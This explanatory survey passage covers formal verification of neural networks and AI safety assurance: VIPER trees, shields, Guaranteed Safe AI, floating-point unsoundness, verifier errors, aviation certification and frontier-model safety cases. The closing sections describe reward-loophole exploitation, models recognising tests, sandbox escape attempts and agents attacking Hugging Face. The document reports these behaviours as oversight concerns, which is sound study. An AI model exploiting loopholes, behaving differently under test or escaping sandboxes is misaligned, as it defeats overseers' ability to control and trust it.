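The last of these certificates becomes invalid if developers change the model that writes the replies, its instructions, its settings or the mix of prompts. If the judge is unchanged, they can calculate a new certificate from a fresh labelled sample. The mix may include attacks, and one of the paper's test sets consists entirely of attempts to get past a model's safety training. But attackers keep inventing new kinds of prompt, and testers can sample only from the kinds they already have.

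## Experiments in replacing or surrounding a learned model with an explicit one

Instead of verifying the network itself, engineers can sometimes train a simpler model to copy it and use the copy, check each answer the network gives, or place a written rule between the network and the machine it controls. The proof is then about something much smaller than the network, but it may cover less of the original problem.

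### Decision trees that imitate a network

A decision tree is easier to verify than a network because a short list of inequalities describes each region in which it gives the same answer throughout. A tree with 769 nodes (questions and answers) has 385 such regions, and a program can check them one at a time. By comparison, the 300 ReLUs of a single ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off patterns.

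Trees are hard to train directly from a reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore train a tree to imitate a network that already performs well. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Let the current player (at first the network, later the latest tree) play the game, and record the situations it reaches.
2. Label each situation with the move the network would make.
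3. Give more weight to situations where a wrong move is costly. The weight is the score the network expects from its own move minus the score it expects from the worst one. If three moves are worth 10, 10 and 9, the weight is 1. If they are worth 10, 0 and 0, it is 10.
4. Train a new tree on a weighted sample of all the situations collected so far, and repeat. At the end, keep the tree that performs best.

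The tree has to learn from its own games because one mistake can take it into situations that the network would never have reached. The weights help keep the tree small. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong, while an earlier method without weights needed 7,967.

| Task | Nodes | Score of tree | Score of network | What the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far each of five game states can change before the tree's move changes |
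| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | The tree never loses, after a repair |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for ten steps |
| Running robot ("half-cheetah") | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | No proof reported |

In simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The ball starts in the top half of the screen, and the proof has to show that it always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument then repeats, so the proof covers games of any length. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, found a losing start. When the ball began near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this by adding a question at the top of the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

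The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the copying had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not tell whether the network had other faults. A proof about the tree therefore protects only people who use the tree, since neither a proof about the tree nor a fault in it shows whether the network is safe.

The pole-balancing proof uses a linear approximation of the motion as well as a limit of ten steps. Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove their most demanding property, that the cart and pole settle back to rest after a small disturbance. Neither the tree nor the network had this property. Both had perfect scores, but the score only required the pole to stay up. They then replaced the network as teacher with an explicit model, a controller calculated from the equations of motion, and proved the property for a tree that imitated it.

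For Atari Pong, the calculation took under three seconds per state. The verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Reluplex was run on a separate network, because the network VIPER copied takes images as input, while the tree takes positions and speeds. Verifiers for networks have become much faster since 2018, so the gap would probably be smaller now.

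The half-cheetah tree scored 4% lower than its network, and it is too large for anyone to understand as a whole. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), people can always extract the rules behind one decision of a deep VIPER tree, but they cannot carry out its calculations themselves. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance. Like any tree learned from data, a VIPER tree is still only partly explicit, but its form makes it easier to verify.

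### Formulas and programs extracted from a network

*Symbolic regression* is a search for a short formula that fits a set of data. Suppose brake trials give these stopping distances:

| Speed v (m/s) | Deceleration a (m/s²) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 40 |
| 20 | 4 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 |

A program tries short formulas first. With only the first two trials, it might stop at 10v/a, which fits both exactly. The third trial rules that formula out, because it gives 20 m instead of 10 m, so the program keeps searching until it finds v²/(2a), which fits all three. If the program had stopped at 10v/a, engineers could have proved many true statements about that formula, but none would have been safe to rely on. At 30 m/s and 5 m/s², the formula gives 60 m, while the car needs 90 m to stop.

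The data can come from measurements or from a trained network. Either way, the only reason to believe the formula at first is that it fits the data. But an engineer can recognise a formula as short as v²/(2a) and then derive it from the laws of motion.

*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea from formulas to programs with loops. Its method, MIPS, looks for the smallest recurrent network that does a task perfectly in tests, then simplifies its weights. It groups the network's internal states into clusters and tries to represent each cluster as a few bits or whole numbers. It then searches for formulas that connect one state to the next and writes them as a Python program.

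One network had learned to add two binary numbers. About 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, which stand for the four possible values of two bits. One bit is the digit to output, and the other is the carry. If b is the old carry and c and d are the next two digits, the extracted program does this:

- output 1 if b + c + d is odd, and otherwise 0;
- carry 1 if b + c + d is more than 1, and otherwise 0.

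The sum b + c + d can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. In all four cases, twice the new carry plus the output equals the sum. This is ordinary column addition in base 2, so the rule works for numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues proved this for every pair of binary numbers using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof does not cover the network, whose internal states are only close to the four exact values.

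Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that a network had already learned perfectly, and it extracted a correct program for 32. They also asked GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, to write programs from examples of inputs and outputs. It solved 30 of the tasks but failed on 13 of the 32 that MIPS solved. MIPS failed at adding in bases 3 to 7, finding the largest number so far and checking whether brackets balance. In some failures the network's internal states were too noisy to sort into exact values, and in others the network stored information as a continuous quantity. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about this work, describes the proved adder as a toy example.

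Another approach trains a model that consists of logical rules from the start, so the rules don't have to be extracted afterwards. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) build networks whose units compute AND and OR, and train them by gradient descent. One network, trained on finished games of tic-tac-toe to predict whether crosses had won, recovered the rules of the game, which anyone can check against the eight winning lines. They also tested their networks on other tables of data, including medical and industrial ones, but not on photographs or free text, and they write that ordinary networks are best at perception.

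Replacement works when a short rule for the task exists and training helps to find it. Engineers can then discard the network and verify the rule as they would any other. Nobody has found a short rule that recognises pedestrians from pixels, so a small decision tree or formula would probably be a poor substitute for a learned pedestrian detector.

Engineers who want to keep the network can still use the formula if they bound the difference between the two. If the formula's estimate exceeds every true stopping distance by at least 2 m, and the network's estimate is always within 1 m of the formula's, then the network's estimate exceeds every true distance by at least 1 m. But proving the 1 m bound again requires a network verifier.

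### Checking each answer

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If a model outputs 83 × 97 as a factorisation of 8,051, a person can check it by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the model produced them. The model can be large, unexplained and often wrong, because the checker rejects its mistakes, although they still waste time.

A model can also write a program together with a formal proof that the program meets its specification. The small trusted core of a proof assistant, its *kernel*, then checks every step. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is an interview with David Dalrymple, who then directed a research programme there. He argues that such a kernel is also useful for training models. A model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the task, but cheating is much harder with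 a proof because a proof has to cover every case.

The same approach can protect people from errors in network verifiers. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, explains that a mature verifier is too complex to prove correct directly, so researchers have it produce evidence that a simpler program can check. The two-neuron network from the earlier section shows what such evidence looks like. For x between 0 and 1, its output is x − 2y, where y is the output of the second ReLU. Suppose somebody suspects that the output can reach 0.6. By the definition of a ReLU,

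y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x − 0.5.

Adding these gives 2y ≥ x − 0.5, so x − 2y is at most 0.5 and cannot reach 0.6. The evidence is the instruction to add those two inequalities. The Farkas lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities is contradictory, some combination of them shows the contradiction. A verifier may search for a long time to find the right combination for each piece of a split problem, but the checker only has to do the arithmetic.

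Researchers first wrote such a proof checker for the verifier Marabou in C++, and rounding and programming errors could still affect it. A later version uses exact arithmetic, and its developers proved it correct in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover. Komendantskaya describes this version as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

A checker cannot detect when a specification fails to capture what people wanted. If the specification for a sorting program required only ascending order, the checker would accept a program that always returns an empty list. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. In mathematics, too, a proof in ordinary prose has to be rewritten in a formal language before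 a kernel can check it, and someone must confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the original.

Many tasks have no such checker. A program can check a timetable against a list of constraints, but it has no written standard for deciding whether a summary is fair or a diagnosis fits the patient. A forecast can be checked only after the events happen. In these cases people rely on human reviewers or a second model, which introduces the same sampling errors and biased judges that certificates for language models already have to allow for.

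### Overriding unsafe actions

A controller must act immediately and often cannot prove that each action is safe before taking it, but engineers can do the proof work in advance. A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes a system as it runs, and a *shield* is a monitor that also replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

In a simple example, a robot drives along a row of grid squares towards a wall at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. At each step, a network proposes a new speed that differs from the old one by at most 1, and the robot moves that many squares. If the robot has 5 free squares ahead and a speed of 2, and the network proposes 3, the move is possible and leaves 2 free squares. But the robot can then slow only to 2, which uses up both squares, and next to 1, which takes it into the wall. A shield that looked just one step ahead would allow the speed of 3 and intervene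 only when the robot could no longer avoid the wall.

To find the states that are already lost, a program works backwards from the crashes:

1. At speed 2 with no free squares, the robot crashes even if it brakes. The same is true at speed 3 with 0 or 1 free squares. The program marks these three states as lost.
2. It then looks for states from which every possible move leads to a crash or a lost state. This adds one more, speed 3 with 2 free squares.
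3. Another pass adds nothing, so the search ends.

The shield allows a speed only if the resulting state is not lost, so speed 1 needs at least 1 free square, speed 2 needs 3, and speed 3 needs 6. In general, speed s needs s(s + 1)/2 free squares, which is the length of the next move plus the robot's braking distance after it. With 5 free squares, the shield rejects the proposed speed of 3 and keeps the speed at 2.

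The robot can always obey this rule. If it has just moved at speed s, it had at least s(s + 1)/2 free squares before the move, so at least s(s − 1)/2 remain. That is enough for speed s − 1, so slowing down by 1 is always allowed. A robot that starts at rest therefore never hits the wall. The proof holds for any network, including one with random weights or one that has been retrained.

The proof assumes that the shield knows the number of free squares and that the brakes work. If a camera and a second network count the squares, a miscount can still cause a crash. The shield also doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its destination, because a network that always proposes a speed of 0 is safe but never moves the robot. In a large or continuous problem, a program cannot list every state, so people need an invariant like the one Prebet and colleagues used for two cars. They used their proved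 condition before deployment to search for inputs on which the network would choose an unsafe action, whereas a shield would apply such a condition while the car is driving.

Ammann says one aim of ARIA's programme is a similar design, in which engineers would certify a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller as a single system.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to extend this approach to advanced AI in general. The paper's 17 authors include Wing and Seshia, who had both written about how hard it is to specify what learned models should do. Their proposal has three components:

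- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the example of the robot on the grid, the rules of movement are the world model, "never hit the wall" is the specification, and the short argument about free squares serves as the verifier. The guarantee may be a proof, an upper bound on a probability, or an estimate that gets closer to the true bound with more computation. Developers don't have to understand the AI system, because the verifier can check the system's outputs.

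Dalrymple and colleagues think that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful systems. They point out that OpenAI had evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

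"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Near the bottom is a simulator that is itself an unexplained network. Higher up are models of cause and effect that experts have audited in full, and above these are models that someone has proved consistent with the laws of physics. A similar scale for specifications includes rules in plain language that another AI interprets, logical formulas in which a network recognises some of the concepts (as in the work of Xie and colleagues), and, at the top, a complete account of everything people want.

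People are among the hardest things to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and that the verifier could require safety for each of them. The proof about two cars already does this by allowing the driver in front to brake as hard as physically possible. For a chatbot, the set of things a reader might do with a reply is far larger, and requiring safety against all of them could rule out almost every useful answer.

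### Objections to Guaranteed Safe AI

Critics of the proposal mostly accept that the proofs would be valid, but doubt that anyone can build the world models. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a specification that limits how harmful the molecules found by automated medical research may be. Proving such a limit would require predicting what a new molecule does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The critical talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares a proposal of this kind in biology to a demand for a thousand years of progress.

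One of Dalrymple and colleagues' three replies is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a fair way to report a guarantee, but the guarantee may be weak. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37%. Raising it to 99.9% requires an ε of one in a million, which someone then has to justify with evidence about the world.

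They also argue that an AI system can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that this would mean sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a proof of safety needs a model that covers every plan. A system's skill may also depend on knowledge that nobody can write down in a form people could audit.

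Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is right, and it is also the main benefit of listing the assumptions for seL4. This is a reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to rely on.

Critics raise two further problems. First, supporters hope that AI systems will help write the world models, but a system that can model human biology or society well enough may already be the kind of system the guarantee was meant to control. Second, a customer who talks to a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system the proof describes. Ammann lists the second problem among the programme's open questions and suggests adapting techniques from cryptography and supply-chain security.

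Supporters answer that engineers can design new systems to make proofs about them feasible. This answer is strongest for software and digital hardware, where people build both the system and much of its environment. Even the critical talk welcomes AI tools that produce verified software, but it argues that they cannot replace work on AI safety and that developers who built them instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

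### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA has put £59 million into testing these ideas. It originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would develop quantitative guarantees for applications.

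The plan has since changed. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, because Dalrymple expected general models to acquire the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million set aside for it went to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the first priority. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

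According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026), the new call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds verified defences and £2 million to £3 million to a team that attacks them. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight funded projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027. Energy grids, medical devices and other physical systems remain later goals, so the programme's main test for now will be whether AI can greatly reduce the effort of proving properties of software and hardware.

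## Reports from running systems and what assessors accept

A proof about a network can be valid and still not cover the system that people use. The computer may round numbers that the proof treats as exact, the verifier may contain a mistake, or the network may be part of a larger system that fails as a whole. Engineers have found examples of each. Aviation regulators and AI developers rely mostly on other kinds of evidence when they decide whether a system may go into use.

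### Why the order of a sum matters

Most verifiers treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but computers usually store numbers in *floating-point* form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, a common format, keeps 53 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵), but just above that only every second one, so the computer has to round 2⁵³ + 1.

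On a computer that rounds down, the result of a sum then depends on the order:

- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because the first step rounds back to 2⁵³ and loses the 1.
- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1, because the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 1.

Over the real numbers, both sums equal 1. The number of digits matters too. Single precision keeps only 24 binary digits, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 there and 1 in double precision.

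Each neuron computes a sum, often of hundreds of terms, and the formula for the network doesn't specify the order in which to add them. Even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways. In practice the order depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once. It can even change from one run to the next, because a graphics processor divides a long sum among many units that work in parallel.

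### Proofs about the formula and not the deployed network

Developers of careful verifiers protect the verifier's own calculations from rounding errors. A verifier that uses interval bounds, for example, rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If it calculates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in that order, it proves that the result is exactly 1, which is correct for the formula. But a computer that adds the same numbers in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ returns 0 in double precision.

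Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this problem affects the main verification methods, including interval bounds, linear bound propagation and zonotopes. All of them can be sound for the ideal formula but unsound for the deployed network. A verifier with perfect arithmetic would not help, because it would also output 1.

The order in which the verifier adds numbers affects the range it computes. For 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, the first step gives a range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2, so the final range is 0 to 2, which contains both possible answers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are reliable if the verifier follows the order that gives the deployed network's lowest or highest result. They also prove that simple rules for finding the lowest result, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always work. They suspect that finding the orders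 that give the lowest and highest results is NP-hard in general.

The deployed network can also differ from the formula because the computer may have to round the weights before using them. Two scores that differ very slightly in the formula can become equal after rounding, and the predicted class then depends on how the program breaks ties.

Szász and colleagues built networks that classify images well in one computing environment and almost always wrongly in another, and every verifier they tested missed the fault in some of them. A hostile supplier could do the same, so refusing any model without a completed proof protects a customer from planted behaviour only if the proof covers the arithmetic of the machine that will run the model. The experiment doesn't measure how often such faults occur in networks built honestly.

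Networks that were not designed to mislead a verifier can also have this problem, although the effect is usually small. Szász and colleagues cite recent work in which researchers produced wrong classifications just by changing the order of a network's operations. This can happen when an input lies very close to the boundary between two classes. A proof that leaves a wide margin between the scores is much less likely to fail in this way than one with a very narrow margin.

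### Making the proof fit the machine

One remedy is *fixed-point* arithmetic, in which every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 1/256, the computer stores 0.25 as 64. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, as long as no partial sum is too large to store. The computer still has to round products to a whole number of steps, but each rounding error is at most one step, so a verifier can include it in its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get proofs that cover the deployed network. Engineers who use it have to show that no sum exceeds the available range, and a coarse step may make the network less accurate.

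Engineers can also keep floating-point numbers and make the environment *deterministic*. They fix the order of every sum, the precision and the rounding rule, and the verifier follows the same steps. The proof applies to one program on one kind of machine. If a new version of the software library changed the order, the engineers would have to repeat the proof. The seL4 team accepted a similar restriction when it extended its proof to the binary code for particular processors.

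A cruder method covers every order of addition at once. When a computer adds n numbers and rounds each step to the nearest value, a standard result limits the error to about (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, this limit is 0.06 in single precision and about 10⁻¹⁰ in double. A verifier could widen each neuron's range by this amount. The extra width would probably make the bounds too loose to be useful after a few layers in single precision, but would usually be negligible in double. The method also works only if the chip rounds each addition as the standard prescribes, but some graphics processors use fewer digits to save time.

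The braking formula v²/(2a) has the same problem on a much smaller scale. A computer rounds once when it squares v and once when it divides, so in double precision a stopping distance of 40 m is wrong by about 10⁻¹⁴ m at most, far less than the width of an atom. An engineer can show this in two lines of working. A large network, by contrast, performs millions or billions of rounded steps, in an order that its developers may not control.

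### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier can also be wrong about the formula itself. Many complete verifiers call general-purpose optimisation software, which uses rounded arithmetic and shortcuts. Szász and colleagues obtained results from eight combinations of verifier and hardware on a network that other researchers had designed in 2021 to trigger such errors. Three combinations, all using optimisation software, wrongly reported that the network was robust. Verifiers that relied only on bound propagation detected the problem.

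Kaulen and colleagues counted the wrong results from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest, in two ways. In the first count, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the specification when they ran it through the network themselves. In the second, they also accepted one that came within a millionth of breaking it. The table shows the totals for the main group of benchmarks, including cases where a program reported a violation without a valid counterexample.

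| Program | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, tolerance of one millionth |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |

For every program, the increase equals the number of claimed proofs dropped from the second count. Kaulen and colleagues added the tolerance because some counterexamples violated a specification on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier contests.

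Suppose an output has to stay below 0.6, and the same input gives 0.6000001 on the verifier's machine and 0.5999999 on the organisers' machine. Under the exact check, the organisers reject the counterexample, so another verifier's claim to have proved the property stands. With the tolerance, they accept the counterexample and treat that claim as false. Neither rule is right in every case, because the true value of the formula may be on either side of 0.6, and a user needs to know the value on their own machine.

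SobolBox accounts for most of the wrong results. It samples inputs, improves the most extreme ones by local search, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound but high-confidence. NNV, which otherwise computes outer bounds, includes a method based on conformal prediction that offers only probabilistic guarantees. A result listed as "proved" may therefore rest on a deduction or on a search that found no violation.

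α,β-CROWN has no recorded errors, but this is encouraging yet limited evidence of its reliability, because a false proof usually counts as correct if no other program finds a counterexample. The CIFAR-100 benchmark includes images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, partly to expose such errors.

*SoundnessBench*, a benchmark from the team behind α,β-CROWN, tests directly for false proofs. All its specifications are false, so a verifier that reports a proof of one very probably contains a bug. Its designers placed some of the counterexamples where the usual search methods are unlikely to find them, since a verifier with errors may report a false proof when it can't find a counterexample. A verifier that passes this test may still be unsound.

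A stronger response is to have the verifier write out its proof for a separate checker, like the one for Marabou that Komendantskaya describes. Other research groups have started to do the same. Checking the proof separately guards against bugs in the verifier, but it doesn't solve the problem that Szász and colleagues found, because a checker with exact arithmetic only confirms a statement about the ideal formula. To cover the deployed network, the statement would also have to describe how the machine rounds and adds.

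### Collisions after acceptable decisions

A network can satisfy every property proved about it and still cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent. The clearest example is ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its ten benchmark properties each concern a single decision, so proving them does not rule out a collision that results from a series of decisions.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran studied the networks and aircraft together, asking whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice ever collides with another. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each piece of advice at once, and the other aircraft flew straight ahead.

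Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state to a grid and worked backwards from collisions to find earlier states from which the networks' advice led to one. When they could not prove the system safe, they made the grid finer. They eventually found starting positions from which the original networks, without the rounding, also steered the aircraft into a collision. The networks were an early prototype, not a product in service.

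A small example shows how this fits with the properties that others had proved. Suppose a drone is flying towards a mast ten steps ahead. At each step, a network tells it to move one metre left, move one metre right or fly straight on. The specification is that the network must never advise "straight on" while the mast is within 3 m of the drone's path. Suppose the network advises "left" when the drone is on course for the mast and "right" when it is a metre to the left of that course. Every decision meets the specification, but the drone alternates between left and right, so after ten steps it is back on its original course and hits the mast.

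A network that always advised "left" would meet the same specification and pass the mast at a distance of 10 m. The specification does not distinguish between the two because it does not cover how one decision affects the next. This effect is stronger in ACAS Xu because the previous advice also determines which network runs next.

The collisions that Bak and Tran found therefore don't contradict the proofs about single decisions. Such a proof is enough to show that the whole system is safe when somebody has derived the requirement from the safety of that system, as Prebet and colleagues did for two cars. The engineers who wrote the ACAS Xu properties chose them as sensible behaviour for the networks, not as steps in a proof that aircraft never collide.

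### What aviation authorities ask for

To certify ordinary aircraft software, engineers must trace each function to a written requirement. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, they must document what the software should do, show by tests that it meets each requirement, and examine how it reacts to failed equipment, invalid inputs and poor sensor data. For a learned model, regulators must also assess the training data and the methods used to validate the model. Developers must establish the model's limits and show that these do not create unacceptable risks. High accuracy alone is not enough, because the model may encounter rare weather or an unusual fault absent from its training data.

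Some of the usual measures of testing mean little for a neural network. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, engineers have to show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly, including both outcomes of each decision in the most critical programs. The code of a ReLU network mostly multiplies and adds, and its only decision is whether a number is above zero. A single input to a network of several hundred neurons will usually produce both outcomes somewhere, so engineers can exercise all the code while learning almost nothing about the weights.

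Aviation authorities already accept proofs about explicit programs. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C, has allowed developers to replace some tests with formal methods. Developers need a precise requirement and a sound method to do this, and learned models often lack a precise requirement.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing separate rules for AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The rules are not yet binding.

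EASA has also published several editions of a concept paper with guidance for developers. The 2024 edition uses the term *learning assurance* for the planned steps developers take to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and estimate how well the model's performance will carry over to new data. EASA also asks them to verify both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft, which addresses part of the gap that Szász and colleagues describe.

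AVweb reports that the June 2026 edition extends this work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that can operate without a person present. The edition therefore covers some explicit models as well as learned ones. Because it includes reinforcement learning, it is relevant to controllers like those of Prebet and colleagues.

Formal verification has a place in this guidance, but a limited one. In 2023, EASA and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for learning assurance. Collins Aerospace also contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP, with three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of requirement for them:

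- *Robustness:* the estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity:* the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
- *If-then rules:* when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

The networks have at most 262,000 parameters, which is small enough for verifiers to analyse. But the first two requirements apply only near selected examples, and none of the three shows that an estimate is right. Maintenance staff could use such a network to schedule repairs, and pilots might one day see its estimates during a flight.

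The aviation standards bodies SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. It is meant to extend the established process, which covers requirements and code, to training data and trained models. It was still a draft at the start of 2025. Like most standards for aircraft software, it covers how developers work and what they record, so following it would not prove that a model is safe.

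The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. It covers whether a network's output stays stable over a stated set of inputs, how strongly the output reacts to changes, which inputs influence it, and which outputs or states the system can reach. It does not set a level of robustness that every network must achieve. An assessor still has to decide whether the chosen inputs and properties matter for the intended use.

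Approval of learned components for critical functions has been slow. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, said the agency might in early 2026 certify an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft, with continuous safety assessment once the system was in service. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics still described AI in commercial aviation as a decision aid that had to meet certification standards before it could take on safety-critical roles. By that account, no learned component yet performed a flight-critical function on a commercial aircraft.

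### How a safety case combines proofs with other evidence

Developers of the most capable language models cannot prove the properties people care about most, and currently use *safety cases* instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI developers did. A safety case divides a claim such as "this car brakes safely for pedestrians" into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

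Suppose that the case for a car rests on three claims:

1. Its camera network misses at most 0.1% of pedestrians. The evidence is 3,000 independent tests without a failure, which supports this limit with 95% confidence.
2. Its controller always brakes in time once the network reports a pedestrian. The evidence is a proof.
3. Its brakes fail at most once in a million stops. The evidence is inspection and service records.

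The chance that at least one part fails is no more than the sum of the separate chances, even if the failures are related. If the proof's assumptions hold, the total is at most 0.1001%. Almost all of it comes from the camera network, so a more detailed proof about the controller would barely change the result. A safety case can benefit from a proof about a small explicit part, but its conclusion is limited by the weakest evidence for any part. An assessor also has to check whether the list of claims is complete, since the sum leaves out anything nobody thought of.

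### Safety cases for frontier language models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published sketches of safety cases in 2024. It judged that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was "probably infeasible". It wrote that a safety case should still be a clear argument that others can check, and should ideally end in an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected a full case to run to hundreds of pages and to include far more detailed measurements than the sketches did.

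OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls a safety case an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that a case for an AI model is hard to make as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant, because each new level of capability brings complexity that people did not plan for.

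The guidelines list working practices and contain no mathematical requirement. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, describes several of them. Under the guidelines, developers should check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They should measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and halt if this passes a set threshold. They should also monitor agents while they work, pause a run automatically before it causes harm, and store the records where nobody can alter them. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company.

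OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company had introduced by November 2026. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outsiders can use it. During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it relies mainly on monitoring and on *sandboxes*, which are closed computing environments without live internet access. It tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to escape. This is again a search for counterexamples, so a failed attempt does not prove that escape is impossible.

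OpenAI also relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can still prevent harm. It adopted stricter rules after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which in its view showed the danger of relying on sandboxes alone. How much the extra layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer missed 1% of dangerous actions and the misses were unrelated, only one dangerous action in 100 million would get past all four. If the same trick defeated every layer, as many as one in 100 could get through. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could also undermine several kinds of evidence at once, so a safety case has to justify any claim of independence.

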